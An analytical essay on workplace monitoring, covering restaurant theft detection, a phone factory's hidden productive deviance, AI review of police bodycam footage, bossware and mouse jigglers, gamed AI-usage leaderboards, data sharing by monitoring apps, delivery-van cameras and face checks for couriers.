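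Managers may also have penalized some servers less openly, by giving more hours to those who looked honest. After the installation, weekly hours rose by about two and a quarter for servers with no record of theft and stayed the same for those with one. If this was a sanction, the servers who missed out had nothing to appeal against, since nobody had accused them of anything.

The study has a few weak points. NCR started sending managers weekly productivity rankings of servers at the same time, which could have raised sales, but sales also rose for bartenders, who weren't ranked. Servers may also have moved to kinds of theft the program couldn't detect, such as taking food home. The researchers tracked the effect separately only for the first three months. Theft kept falling over that period, but the gain in revenue shrank, and the effect of the hospital badges didn't peak until month 20.

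The 2013 draft concluded that misconduct results primarily from managerial policies rather than from differences in people's ethics. In the published version, Pierce and colleagues (2015) say only that misconduct is not solely a matter of individual ethics and that policies can influence it. The evidence better supports the milder claim, because many thieves changed their behaviour under a new policy, but most servers had no flagged thefts even under the old one.

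### What the phone workers were hiding

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found that workers at a phone factory in southern China hid things from their managers to get more work done, unlike a restaurant server who hides a stolen lemonade. The factory was then the second largest phone factory in the world and belonged to a company he calls Precision. Managers could see across floors as long as football fields, and the colour of each person's hat showed their job. A chart at each workstation set out the correct way to do the task.

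Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers for a month. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Their colleagues taught them a faster way to do each job, then the official way, which they were to use whenever a manager, auditor or customer came by. Brightly coloured hats made visitors easy to spot, and some line supervisors warned workers of visits.

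Most of the tricks were small. One task was to attach barcode stickers to metal covers, fit the covers to circuit boards and scan each code. Under the official method, workers handled the boards one at a time and took each off the rack twice. Instead, they scanned the codes while the stickers were still in rows on the roll, and one student estimated that they could then apply the stickers at least four times faster. Workers also cut the fingertips off their gloves and put extra people at busy stations where the rules allowed only one. Before an important visit, someone led the extra people to a rest area.

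The workers hid their improvements even though the company wanted them, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. "Everyone is happy: management sees what they want to see," one worker said. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they weren't protecting a bonus. They said that explaining a better method to management took more effort than concealing it, because an engineer would ask for data they didn't have, and managers would blame the departure from the chart if anything went wrong on the line.

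Bernstein calls this productive deviance. Following the charts was a proxy for efficient, defect-free production, but engineers had written them before anyone had done the task 2,400 times in a shift. When a component was faulty or a colleague fell behind, following the chart could slow the line down, and workers then served the aim better by departing from it. A system that flagged every departure would have identified them accurately but reduced the number of phones produced.

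Some of the tricks may have hurt quality. Workers said that bare fingertips did no harm, but they had little way of knowing whether a circuit board would fail a year later. Checking two phones at once might let a defect through. Bernstein's evidence covers the combined effect of all the changes on output that passed the factory's quality checks, so it does not show that each change was harmless.

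### Curtains on the production line

Ten months later Bernstein returned, planning an experiment that would make the lines even more visible. His preparations included a curtain between two lines, and a worker told one of his student observers that everyone would be more productive if curtains went all the way round. Bernstein dropped his plan and tested the worker's idea instead.

The factory had 16 lines making USB data cards, each with a day and a night shift. Bernstein randomly picked two lines, put curtains around them for five months and compared them with the other 14. The factory's computers kept counting every unit, and managers could still walk in.

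| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines, both shifts | 216 | 240 |
| Other lines, both shifts | 219 | 218 |
| Curtained lines, night shift | 212 | 247 |
| Other lines, night shift | 219 | 221 |

Output behind the curtains rose by about 11%, while the other lines barely changed. People sometimes work harder just because they know they are in an experiment, but the night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, and it improved the most.

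Workers behind the curtain learned their neighbours' jobs and moved to wherever work was piling up. On one line, a supervisor asked people to copy down the English error messages that kept stopping them, and had an engineer translate them. Many were only prompts to try again. Workers also saved the time they had spent keeping lookout and putting on a show. The people Bernstein's team interviewed attributed about a third of the gain to such quick fixes, a third to trying new methods and a third to fewer interruptions.

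The workers behind the curtain also kept two sets of figures. A whiteboard outside still showed smooth hourly totals that always met the target. Inside, at the workers' request, a large monitor displayed the real count, which they needed to do the job. The whiteboard had become a case of proxy substitution, since its main use was to keep managers from coming over to complain.

Bernstein curtained only two lines in one factory, which is a narrow base for a general theory. He could not remove the curtains to see whether output fell again, because the busy season intervened and then more than half the workers left. Being seen can also raise output, as in a study he cites of supermarket cashiers who worked faster when a quick colleague could see them, though that colleague had no power to reprimand them.

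### Watching the method or the result

The curtain stopped the factory's managers from watching people work, but they could still count the good units produced. The experiment suggests that when an employer already has a prompt and reliable count of what it wants, policing workers' methods as well can do harm. It is not evidence against measuring output, because the managers had that count throughout.

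Hospitals have to monitor a method, hand washing, rather than its result, because an infection may appear days after the lapse that caused it and nobody can tell whose hands were responsible. Strong evidence supports hand washing, and nurses are unlikely to find a shortcut that makes it unnecessary. In the restaurants, the forbidden act was itself the loss the employer wanted to prevent, so a correctly flagged act could not be useful work, though a false flag could still do harm.

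The severity of sanctions explains less of the difference than one might expect. In Belot and Schröder's coin experiment, monitoring improved the work only when penalties were harsh, but theft in the restaurants fell even though managers fired few people. Servers may have feared harsher penalties, since theft is a crime. At the phone factory, the students saw nothing more serious than a few warnings, which were enough to keep workers from trying new methods openly.

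Workers' views of the aim also matter. Caregivers wanted clean hands for their patients' sake, and monitoring could displace that motive. A server who had been pocketing lemonade money had no similar commitment to the restaurant's revenue. The phone workers shared the factory's aim, and even boasted in the evening about their line's output. They rejected only the official way of reaching it. Managers who saw a worker departing from the chart could easily have mistaken that worker for a slacker.

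### AI reviews of police footage

Several recent field trials have tested AI monitoring of police officers in the United States. Many officers wear body cameras, but supervisors have time to watch only a fraction of the recordings. Truleo's software reviews every recording and rates how professionally officers speak to people.

The results are promising but uneven. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials at large agencies. At one agency, which was under a consent decree (a legal agreement to reform), officers had significantly fewer interactions that fell below professional standards. At the other, which had no outside oversight, officers had more interactions rated as highly professional. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* describes a six-month trial in two smaller Arizona departments. It found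 no statistically significant improvement in the professionalism ratings. Officers in one of the departments used force less often, but when the researchers pooled the two departments, that result depended on how they corrected for testing many outcomes at once.

The figures on force deserve more attention than the ratings, even though they are less reliable, because Truleo both coaches the officers and produces their professionalism scores. A higher score could mean that officers treat people better or that they have learned what raises their scores. For example, officers earn professionalism points for using more than 25 words to explain something. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reports that some officers told researchers they were deliberately playing by Truleo's rules. Ian Adams, one of the researchers, wondered whether it matters "that there's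 not a true change of heart".

For a driver at the roadside it may not matter much, if the 26 words explain why the officer stopped the car. Padding would be another matter. The count of words cannot distinguish a real explanation from waffle, but an officer who swears less really has sworn less, whatever the motive. In Aurora, Colorado, profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. (Aurora was under a consent decree too, so this may be one of the two agencies in the 2026 study.)

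Aurora let its $250,000 contract lapse the following March. If its officers respond as the hospital caregivers did, their language could become worse than before the city adopted the software. The city could check by having someone score a sample of later recordings, as the hospitals did by leaving the counters running in their dispensers.

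## Activity tracking and entry badges in offices

The phone factory's managers could leave workers alone behind a curtain because computers still counted every good unit. Few offices have a count like that. Nobody can measure how much sound legal advice a person produces in a week, so employers who want to monitor office staff often measure signs of presence instead, such as mouse movement or badge taps at the door. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) describes thousands of employers using monitoring tools that spread widely during the coronavirus pandemic, when managers could no longer see their staff in person.

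### From keystrokes to a score

Activity software, often called bossware, runs on the worker's computer or phone. Munn, a researcher at the University of Queensland, describes programs that track app use, mouse clicks and keystrokes, turn these into a "productivity" score and flag anomalies. The simplest score is the share of time the worker spends using the keyboard or mouse. Hubstaff, a widely used product, divides the day into ten-minute blocks and counts each second with a keystroke or mouse movement as active, so a worker active in 300 of a block's 600 seconds scores 50%.

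Some invented workers would score as follows under a rule like this.

| What the worker does for ten minutes | Active seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Types a long, rambling email | 420 | 70% |
| Reads a contract, scrolling every 20 seconds | 30 | 5% |
| Calms an angry client on the phone | 0 | 0% |
| Sleeps while a gadget nudges the mouse every second | 600 | 100% |

Many programs that track activity also take screenshots. A screenshot of a contract would support an employee's claim to have been reading it, although the screen would look the same if the employee had fallen asleep. Other programs sort apps and websites into productive and unproductive ones, so somebody has to decide how to classify YouTube when a designer is using it to follow a tutorial.

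Some employers use activity tracking to penalize workers. In December 2024 CNIL, the French data protection regulator, fined a property company 40,000 euros over software that logged a pause whenever a worker neither typed nor moved the mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct unexplained pauses from the worker's pay. CNIL objected that people may well be working during such a pause, for example in a meeting or on the phone.

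Accurate measurements can also mislead managers about an employee's work. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in evaluations why she took so long with each patient. Her patients had chronic illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease, and she often needed an interpreter, which made conversations longer. Even if the recorded times were correct, a manager who compared them with a colleague's could have concluded that she was slow, when her patients needed more time.

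Point systems can cause the same problem in jobs that involve little computer work. Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram reported in The New York Times in 2022 that a hospice provider in Minnesota had given its chaplains as little as one point for visiting a dying patient and a quarter of a point for phoning grieving relatives. One chaplain admitted to sometimes making very brief visits to collect points. If the patient was asleep, looking into the room and speaking briefly with the nurse counted as a visit.

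Employers can see much of this activity without buying special software. Privacy International's *WFH* found features in Microsoft's Office 365 that could let an employer see all communications and activity on Microsoft's services without the employees' knowledge. In 2020 Microsoft also launched a Productivity Score that showed how much named individuals used tools such as email and chat. After criticism, the company removed the names and left only totals for the whole organisation. An employer can still use the score to see whether staff have adopted a new program, but not to pick out a person to warn.

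### Simulated work

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, fired more than a dozen employees in its wealth- and investment-management unit in May 2024 for pretending to type. The bank's filings with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, cited "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). The bank said it does not tolerate unethical behaviour. Many of those dismissed had joined within the previous two years, but at least one had been there for more than seven, according to City AM's *Bankers fired for ‘simulating’ being at their keyboards*.

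InvestmentNews reports that mouse movers, or mouse jigglers, which imitate activity, sell for less than $20, and that people on Reddit and TikTok shared tips for using them. It adds that the filings don't make clear whether the employees were working from home. The filings also don't show how much real work the employees left undone. Someone might buy a jiggler to hide that they aren't working, or because they read on paper for hours and worry about looking idle.

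The bank can fairly answer that faking a record is dishonest however much work got done, and that a firm handling other people's savings needs staff who don't do it. Dismissing staff for faking also spares the employer from having to prove that anyone was idle. The activity score may be a poor measure of work, but faking it becomes a separate offence once staff learn how.

Activity data are more convincing when other evidence supports them. In January 2023 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on the case of Karlee Besse, an accountant who worked from home. Her employer's tracking software showed no activity to match about 50 hours on her timesheets. She said she had been working on paper, but the software also logged printing, and she had printed far too little to fill those hours. The tribunal ordered her to repay the wages. If the software had counted only keystrokes, the employer would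 have had trouble disproving her explanation, and a colleague who really had worked on paper would have had just as much trouble proving it.

Faking activity is one of several ways staff respond. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workers in different sectors since the pandemic, lists commiseration, obfuscation, soldiering (deliberately working more slowly than one could) and quitting. Workers mostly do these things alone or with a few colleagues, which the study interprets as a sign of how little power they have.

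### Counting the use of AI

In 2026 several technology companies began counting how much AI their own staff used. They measured it in tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes. A token is about three quarters of a word, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*. The companies wanted staff to adopt AI tools, which they expected to make staff more productive. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said that something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

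Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in the year began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. In May the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that some employees were giving AI agents needless work to raise their numbers. They used MeshClaw, an in-house tool that can sort email and do other tasks on its own. Amazon had told staff that the figures would not affect their evaluations, but several believed that managers were looking at them anyway. One said that tracking usage "creates perverse incentives".

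The report relies on anonymous employees' accounts of their colleagues' behavior, so it can't show how common the practice was. But Amazon later confirmed there was a problem. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, the company scrapped a leaderboard called Kirorank, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to use AI just for the sake of using it. Treadwell said the company had built the dashboard with good intentions, but it had ended up creating extra costs.

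At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude, which ranked about 85,000 colleagues. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per person, or roughly 500 million words, far more than anyone could read in a month. Heavy use isn't proof of waste. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. But one engineer's results can't show that the ranking as a whole tracked useful work, and employees who imitated his token use may not have become as productive.

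A mouse jiggler costs its owner a few dollars and uses almost no electricity, but the employer pays for every wasted AI token. That may be why the companies noticed the waste so quickly. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping how much AI their staff could use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Within a few months, some Meta employees probably went from competing to use the most AI to worrying about a limit.

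Amazon replaced raw token counts with "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as useful AI-generated code. This measure is closer to the aim because an engineer can't raise it by leaving an agent to generate text overnight, but someone has to judge which code is useful. Depending on how Amazon normalises the count, engineers might still raise it by splitting one change into several.

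New guidance for Amazon's engineers followed in October. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo calls token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. If AI doesn't help with someone's work, the memo says, that is "a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document why and tell a manager. Engineers can therefore explain the result before anyone draws a conclusion, an opportunity the returns depot never gave its workers.

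The company still collects the figures, however. The same memo says that adoption still correlates well with the outputs that matter, and encourages managers to look at the people in the top and bottom tenths of their teams. It calls the metrics appropriate to use, with care, when people think about their careers and their organisation's performance. This falls some way short of scoring engineers by tokens, but it departs from the company's assurance in May that the figures would play no part in evaluations, so employees who doubted that assurance had some reason to.

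### The average effect of monitoring

Cases like these are memorable partly because something went wrong, so a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a better idea of what usually happens. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 separate samples. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

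Such small correlations are hard to picture, so the last column below converts them into probabilities. The conversion assumes two equal-sized groups, one monitored and one not, with each group's scores following a bell curve. A figure of 50% means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Chance that a random monitored worker scores higher than a random unmonitored one |
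|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 44% |
| Stress | 0.11 | 56% |
| Performance | −0.01 | 49% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 55% |

Counterproductive behaviour means deliberately breaking the organisation's norms, for example by wasting its resources or working less than agreed. None of these effects is large. The performance figure matters most for employers, because better performance is the main reason they give for monitoring. Siegel and colleagues had predicted an improvement and registered that prediction before the analysis.

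A larger meta-analysis by Ravid, White and colleagues reached much the same result. It first appeared in 2020 as a working paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, and the final version, published in Personnel Psychology in 2023, covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but it did find more stress whatever the type of monitoring. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. Openness therefore seems worthwhile, but an employer shouldn't expect it to remove the stress. The two analyses must share many of the same underlying studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two new experiments would be.

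An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. The hospital badges increased hand washing, while hiding the phone workers from view increased output, and a meta-analysis that included both might find no effect. Some of the variation may come from the type of task, since people in laboratory experiments do simple tasks better and complex tasks worse when they know a system is monitoring them. But many of those experiments bear little resemblance to real jobs. In one that Siegel and colleagues mention, students put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably understate the effects on satisfaction, stress and performance in real workplaces.

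The purpose of the monitoring may also matter. In a working paper, Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with higher performance. In an earlier analysis of monitoring as a way of giving feedback, Carroll (2006) found that more monitoring was associated with better performance.

### Call centres

The best evidence in favour of monitoring comes from call centres. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, studied how often supervisors used monitoring systems, whereas most earlier research had only compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones. In one firm, employees scored higher on call quality when they were assessed more often. In two other call centres, Bhave matched reports from supervisors and employees with data from the monitoring system. Employees whose supervisors used the system more often did their main tasks better and did more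 than their job required, such as helping colleagues.

These results contradict the meta-analyses less than they seem to. Everyone in Bhave's studies was monitored, so the studies compared supervisors who used the recordings a lot with supervisors who used them little. Monitoring software may well do nothing if nobody looks at the data, but it may do some good if a supervisor listens to a call and discusses it with the worker the next day. A recorded call is also a much more direct measure of good service than a keystroke count, since the person assessing it can hear whether the customer got help.

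The studies measured a correlation, though, and attentive supervisors probably help their teams in other ways too. The better scores came partly from the assessments themselves, so employees may have learned what the assessors listen for. Improving calls this way may also harm workers, because Siegel and colleagues found signs that feedback and performance targets worsen monitoring's effects on well-being.

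Monitoring can also change what workers think their job is. Bhave describes a 1988 survey of monitored and unmonitored employees in the same firm about what counted most in their evaluations. Among monitored employees, 80% named the quantity of their work, while 85% of unmonitored employees named its quality. The survey doesn't show that quality fell, but it does show proxy substitution beginning in how employees understood their jobs, even if their work hadn't yet suffered. A call centre might avoid some of this by assessing the calls themselves.

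### Do monitored staff break more rules?

There is only weak evidence that monitoring keeps workers honest, a benefit for which an employer might accept some extra stress. Bhave expected workers to shirk less when supervisors used the system more, but found no significant relationship. The pooled figure from Siegel and colleagues links monitoring to slightly more rule-breaking.

In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel, Julena Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 employees in the United States and found that monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, work slowly on purpose and steal office equipment. This could simply mean that employers monitor the people they have reason to distrust, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic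 monitoring cheated more than the others.

Thiel and colleagues propose that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. In their view, monitored people start to leave judgments about right and wrong to whoever runs the monitoring, and begin to see anything the system lets through as allowed. In the experiment, monitored people were more likely to say that the person overseeing the monitoring was responsible for how they behaved. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

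Siegel and colleagues describe a different possible cause, which is that workers may see monitoring as a sign of distrust and mistreat the employer in return. This resembles Belot and Schröder's explanation for the students who returned their coins late. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving people a chance to cheat someone other than the employer, such as a charity. Workers who had stopped feeling responsible might still cheat, but resentful workers would have no reason to.

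Neither explanation fits the restaurants, where theft fell. Theft may have fallen there because the software reported it specifically and the servers knew this. A worker whose employer logs mouse movements has no reason to expect the software to detect stolen office supplies.

### From the door to the disciplinary file

Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* traces the time clock to the 1880s, when the brothers Willard and Harlow Bundy invented a mechanical "key recorder". Salaried office staff mostly didn't have to use time clocks, but many got electronic entry badges, which companies issued to keep strangers out of the building. Badge systems can also record whose badge opened a door and when, which is most of what a time clock records.

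Amazon began using badge records from its corporate offices as evidence for discipline within about a year. It told office staff to come in at least three days a week from May 2023. According to Business Insider, Amazon had previously tracked attendance only through anonymised badge data, but that year it began giving employees and their managers individual records. In August, Amazon emailed people whose badges showed too few visits, and conceded that it might have contacted some by mistake.

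Badge records then began to affect whether Amazon employees kept their jobs and whether they were promoted. Under guidance that Business Insider described in October 2023, managers were to start with a private conversation and could eventually dismiss an employee who still didn't comply. In November, Amazon told staff that anyone who fell short of the attendance rule would need a vice president's approval to be promoted.

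Employees adapted by "coffee badging", which means tapping in, having a coffee with somebody and going home. Business Insider reported that by July 2024 Amazon was telling some teams that a visit had to last at least two hours to count, and others at least six. A longer minimum is harder to game, but it isn't a much better proxy for Amazon's aim, which was for people to learn from each other and work together in the office. Someone who spends six hours there on video calls to another city still satisfies the rule.

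Badge records also produce false positives when they are used to identify absences. The log doesn't record an employee who follows a colleague through an open door or spends the week at a customer's premises. A security guard checking the log after a burglary would treat such gaps as normal, but a manager checking attendance may not. The employee then has to reconstruct where she was on a particular day months earlier.

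Employers are entitled to require attendance and to check it, and an employee who never comes in has little reason to object when they do. This is still scope creep, because data collected to control doors was later used in decisions about promotion and dismissal. A company that had planned from the start to record attendance might have designed the system differently, for instance by letting staff correct the record each week.

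### Purpose limitation

The EU's GDPR addresses this situation through the principle of purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Unlike data minimisation, this principle can restrict how an employer uses data it was entitled to collect.

The principle doesn't forbid all reuse. If the worker hasn't consented and no law specifically allows the new use, the employer must ask whether it is compatible with the old one. The GDPR lists what to consider:

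- how closely the two purposes are linked
- the context in which the employer collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could do to those people
- whether safeguards exist, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Suppose a firm logs door entries for security. Checking the log to see who was in the building when a laptop disappeared is part of the original purpose. Counting how many people come in on Fridays, to decide how many desks to rent, is a different purpose but would probably be acceptable, because it needs no names and harms nobody. Using the log to warn an employee about her attendance is only loosely related to security and could lead to her losing her job, so the firm would find that much harder to defend.

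The firm could still lawfully discipline staff over attendance if it told them that from next month it would use the doors to record attendance, and showed that it had a legal basis for doing so. The principle would require it to announce and defend the change, but would not prevent the discipline. How much this protects staff depends on how narrowly the employer has to describe its purposes. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) observes that organisations monitor staff to check productivity, protect sensitive assets, enforce workplace policies and meet legal obligations. Requiring specific purposes is meant to stop an employer from claiming all four in general terms from the start, but nobody can say exactly how specific the purposes must be.

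Norway's Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the principle in 2013. A waste company had recorded the positions of its trucks to manage collection rounds, then compared the records with a driver's timesheets. The court ruled the comparison unlawful because it was incompatible with the original purpose, but awarded the driver no compensation.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind for private employers. California's privacy law has covered employees since 2023. It requires a company's use of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose the company collected the data for, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context.

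### Data that leave the employer

Workers can object to a new use of their data only if they find out about it, which is harder when the data go to companies they have never heard of. Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data*, tested nine monitoring products: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, Vericlock and When I Work. They signed up as an employer, created accounts for a boss and for employees, and logged in on websites and apps. They recorded the internet traffic with HTTP Toolkit, which intercepts the data a device sends and shows where it goes.

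All nine products sent identifying details, such as the person's name, email address and employer, to outside companies within a single session. Kaplan and colleagues counted 121 cases, 76 involving managers' accounts and 45 involving other workers' accounts. The recipients included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. Logging in through a web browser led to far more sharing than using the phone app.

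The products also sent details of online activity, such as IP addresses, device information and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Each product contacted between 14 and 54 domains. Three of the nine can track a worker's precise location at any time, even when the app is in the background and possibly after the worker has clocked out. Three can require workers to grant access to the phone's motion sensors before clocking in.

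In their public documents, only Hubstaff and Time Doctor named the companies they share data with, and the researchers saw traffic to other companies that neither had listed. A worker who read the whole privacy policy would still not have known where her email address went, and presumably neither would the employer who chose the product.

Some of the sharing is routine. The recipients included Stripe, which processes payments, and Intercom, which provides customer-service software, and a small software company can hardly run without such suppliers. Northeastern University's press release refers to "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies", but the study counted 145 domains, and one company can own several, as Google does. The study doesn't list screenshots or activity scores among the data shared. However, the researchers could see only what left the browser or the app, so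 they would have missed any data a vendor later passed on from its own servers.

The researchers sent their findings to all nine companies and four replied, according to Northeastern Global News' *Workers' information shared with third-party companies, new research reveals* (2026). A Time Doctor chatbot thanked them and said that such communications may serve legitimate purposes and need reviewing in context. When I Work asked them to send the findings again. Hubstaff promised a response by five o'clock on the day of publication. Deputy gave the fullest answer, from its chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale. He said that using a network of trusted vendors is standard practice, and that Deputy shares only the minimum data necessary, the vast majority of which can't be used to identify anyone. That may be true by volume, but Deputy was among the nine products that sent identifying details.

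Kaplan and colleagues want lawmakers to ban all sale and sharing of worker data. They argue that telling people about data practices and asking for consent has repeatedly failed, and a worker who must install the app to get paid cannot realistically refuse. A complete ban would also prohibit sharing data with a payment processor, so a workable law would probably have to let vendors share data with suppliers but forbid those suppliers to use it for their own purposes.

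Worker data could also be used to train AI. Records of how people move through a spreadsheet or answer a customer could help a developer build software that does the same work. Northeastern University published the study with the researchers' list of questions that companies should have to answer about worker data, and the list covers AI training. The researchers did not find that any of the nine vendors or their partners had used the data this way, but intercepted traffic couldn't have shown it, because it reveals only who received the data and not what they did next. This use would be particularly hard to undo, because a developer can't easily remove one person's keystrokes from a trained model, whereas Amazon can delete a month of scan records when a court objects to how long it kept them.

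## Camera alerts, face checks and account removal for drivers and couriers

In an office, a low activity score usually goes to a manager, who may ignore it. People who drive or deliver through an app often lack that protection, because the company that checks them also assigns each job and can stop assigning them work at any moment. Platforms call the suspension or closure of a worker's account "deactivation". Steve McDougall, a courier in Gloucester, Massachusetts, earned about $900 a week on an e-bike from Uber Eats and DoorDash, and fitted the work around a teenage daughter and two disabled parents, according to The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025). For a courier like him, a blocked account means no pay from that platform until it lifts the block.

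### Cameras in Amazon's vans

Most drivers of Amazon's delivery vans work for small contractors, not for Amazon. In 2021 Amazon began equipping the vans with Driveri, a camera system from Netradyne. It detects traffic violations and poor driving, warns the driver, and collects data that Amazon can use to evaluate drivers, according to Engadget's *Amazon will use AI-powered cameras to monitor delivery vans and drivers*. Rolling through a stop sign, following another car too closely or looking down at a phone can trigger an alert.

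The penalty reaches the driver indirectly, through the contractor. Flagged events count against the contractor's scorecard, which directly affects the contractor's income, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*. Drivers also get their own weekly rating, according to a Motherboard investigation republished in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about harm from AI. The owner of one delivery company told Motherboard that Amazon was really using the cameras "not to pay delivery companies", and that he had received no training on them. Amazon said it trains every contractor. An owner who loses money over a flagged event has good reason to be hard on the driver but cannot change what the camera flags.

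Some flags are plainly wrong. Fortune (2023) reported a complaint from a driver named Girts that a colleague got a violation for using his phone when he was only scratching his beard. A reviewer who watches the video can cancel that flag. Girts also said she had to pull over to drink her coffee, because taking a sip while moving counts as distracted driving. A flag for that would be correct under the rule, so a driver who thinks the rule is too strict would have no error to appeal.

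Amazon says contractors can appeal a safety event and have it removed from the scorecard. But the Washington Examiner points out that appeals take time and effort, and if an appeal is more trouble than the flag, the flag will stand even if it was wrong. Motherboard reported in May 2021 that some contractors told drivers to switch off Mentor, a separate phone app that scored their driving, so that they could go faster and finish their routes. This defeated the aim of the monitoring, but like the truckers with electronic logs, these drivers had a delivery target that the safety system did not relax.

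Amazon's figures, which came without a comparison group, suggest that the cameras reduce accidents. A spokesperson told Fortune that collisions had fallen by 35% since the company started using the cameras, and denied that they serve any purpose other than safety. Amazon also reported 48% fewer accidents during a pilot between April and October 2020, when the pandemic had emptied many roads.

Researchers have tested older in-cab cameras more carefully. In 2011, Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech published a study of two trucking companies. For four weeks, the cameras recorded risky events without feedback to drivers or managers. For the next 13 weeks, a light showed drivers when the camera had recorded an event, and managers used the videos to coach them. Risky events per 10,000 miles fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other.

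That study had no control group, but a later one from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health did. Jennifer Bell and her colleagues (2017) followed 315 vehicles for about two years. Warning lights alone made no significant difference compared with the control group, while lights plus coaching from a supervisor roughly halved the odds of risky driving.

Cameras can reduce risky driving, at least as the cameras measure it, but much of the benefit seems to come from the coaching afterwards. An alert in the cab is more like the lights than the coaching. Whether Amazon's drivers get similar coaching depends on the contractor, who may only tell them about a bad scorecard.

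### How false flags come to outnumber true ones

The beard story doesn't show how often the cameras are wrong, but even a small error rate can make most flags false when real breaches are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs 10,000 checks and 100 of them involve a real breach. If the system catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 checks, it will raise 95 true flags and 198 false ones. About two flags in three are wrong, although the company could truthfully advertise that its system gets 98% of checks right.

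The result depends heavily on how common breaches are. With the same software, it changes as follows.

| Checks that involve a breach | True flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |

An enforcement system that succeeds in changing people's behaviour moves down this table. As real breaches become rarer, a growing share of the flags falls on people who did nothing wrong. A supervisor who learned to trust the flags in the first month may therefore trust them too much by the twelfth.

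False flags also accumulate over time. If an innocent driver has a 0.5% chance of a false flag on each shift, the chance of having at least one on record after 200 shifts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. A full-time driver works that many shifts in less than a year.

Acting only on the third flag protects most innocent drivers if errors are random. With an average error rate of 0.5% per shift, only about 8% of them will reach three flags in 200 shifts. But the rule does almost nothing for drivers whom the software misjudges repeatedly, perhaps because of their glasses or the way they sit. If it misjudges 5% of drivers on one shift in ten and never misjudges the rest, the average error rate is still 0.5%, but each driver in that 5% can expect about 20 false flags over the same 200 shifts.

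### Face checks at Uber Eats

Uber's face checks may produce errors that are concentrated in this way. The checks compare a courier's selfie with the photo on the account to make sure that the registered person is making the delivery. If the system finds a mismatch, the courier can lose access to the app.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, had worked for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019 and kept having trouble with the checks, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). In 2021 Uber told him it was removing his account because of "continued mismatches", BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports. He brought a race discrimination claim, with funding from the EHRC and the App Drivers and Couriers Union. The union said the number of selfies the app required amounted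 to racial harassment.

Repeated mismatches are strong evidence against a courier only if each check is independent evidence. If the software is bad at recognizing his face, a tenth failed selfie adds little to the first. A courier who had lent his account to a friend would also produce a string of mismatches, so counting them doesn't distinguish the two cases, though a person who looked carefully at the pictures probably could.

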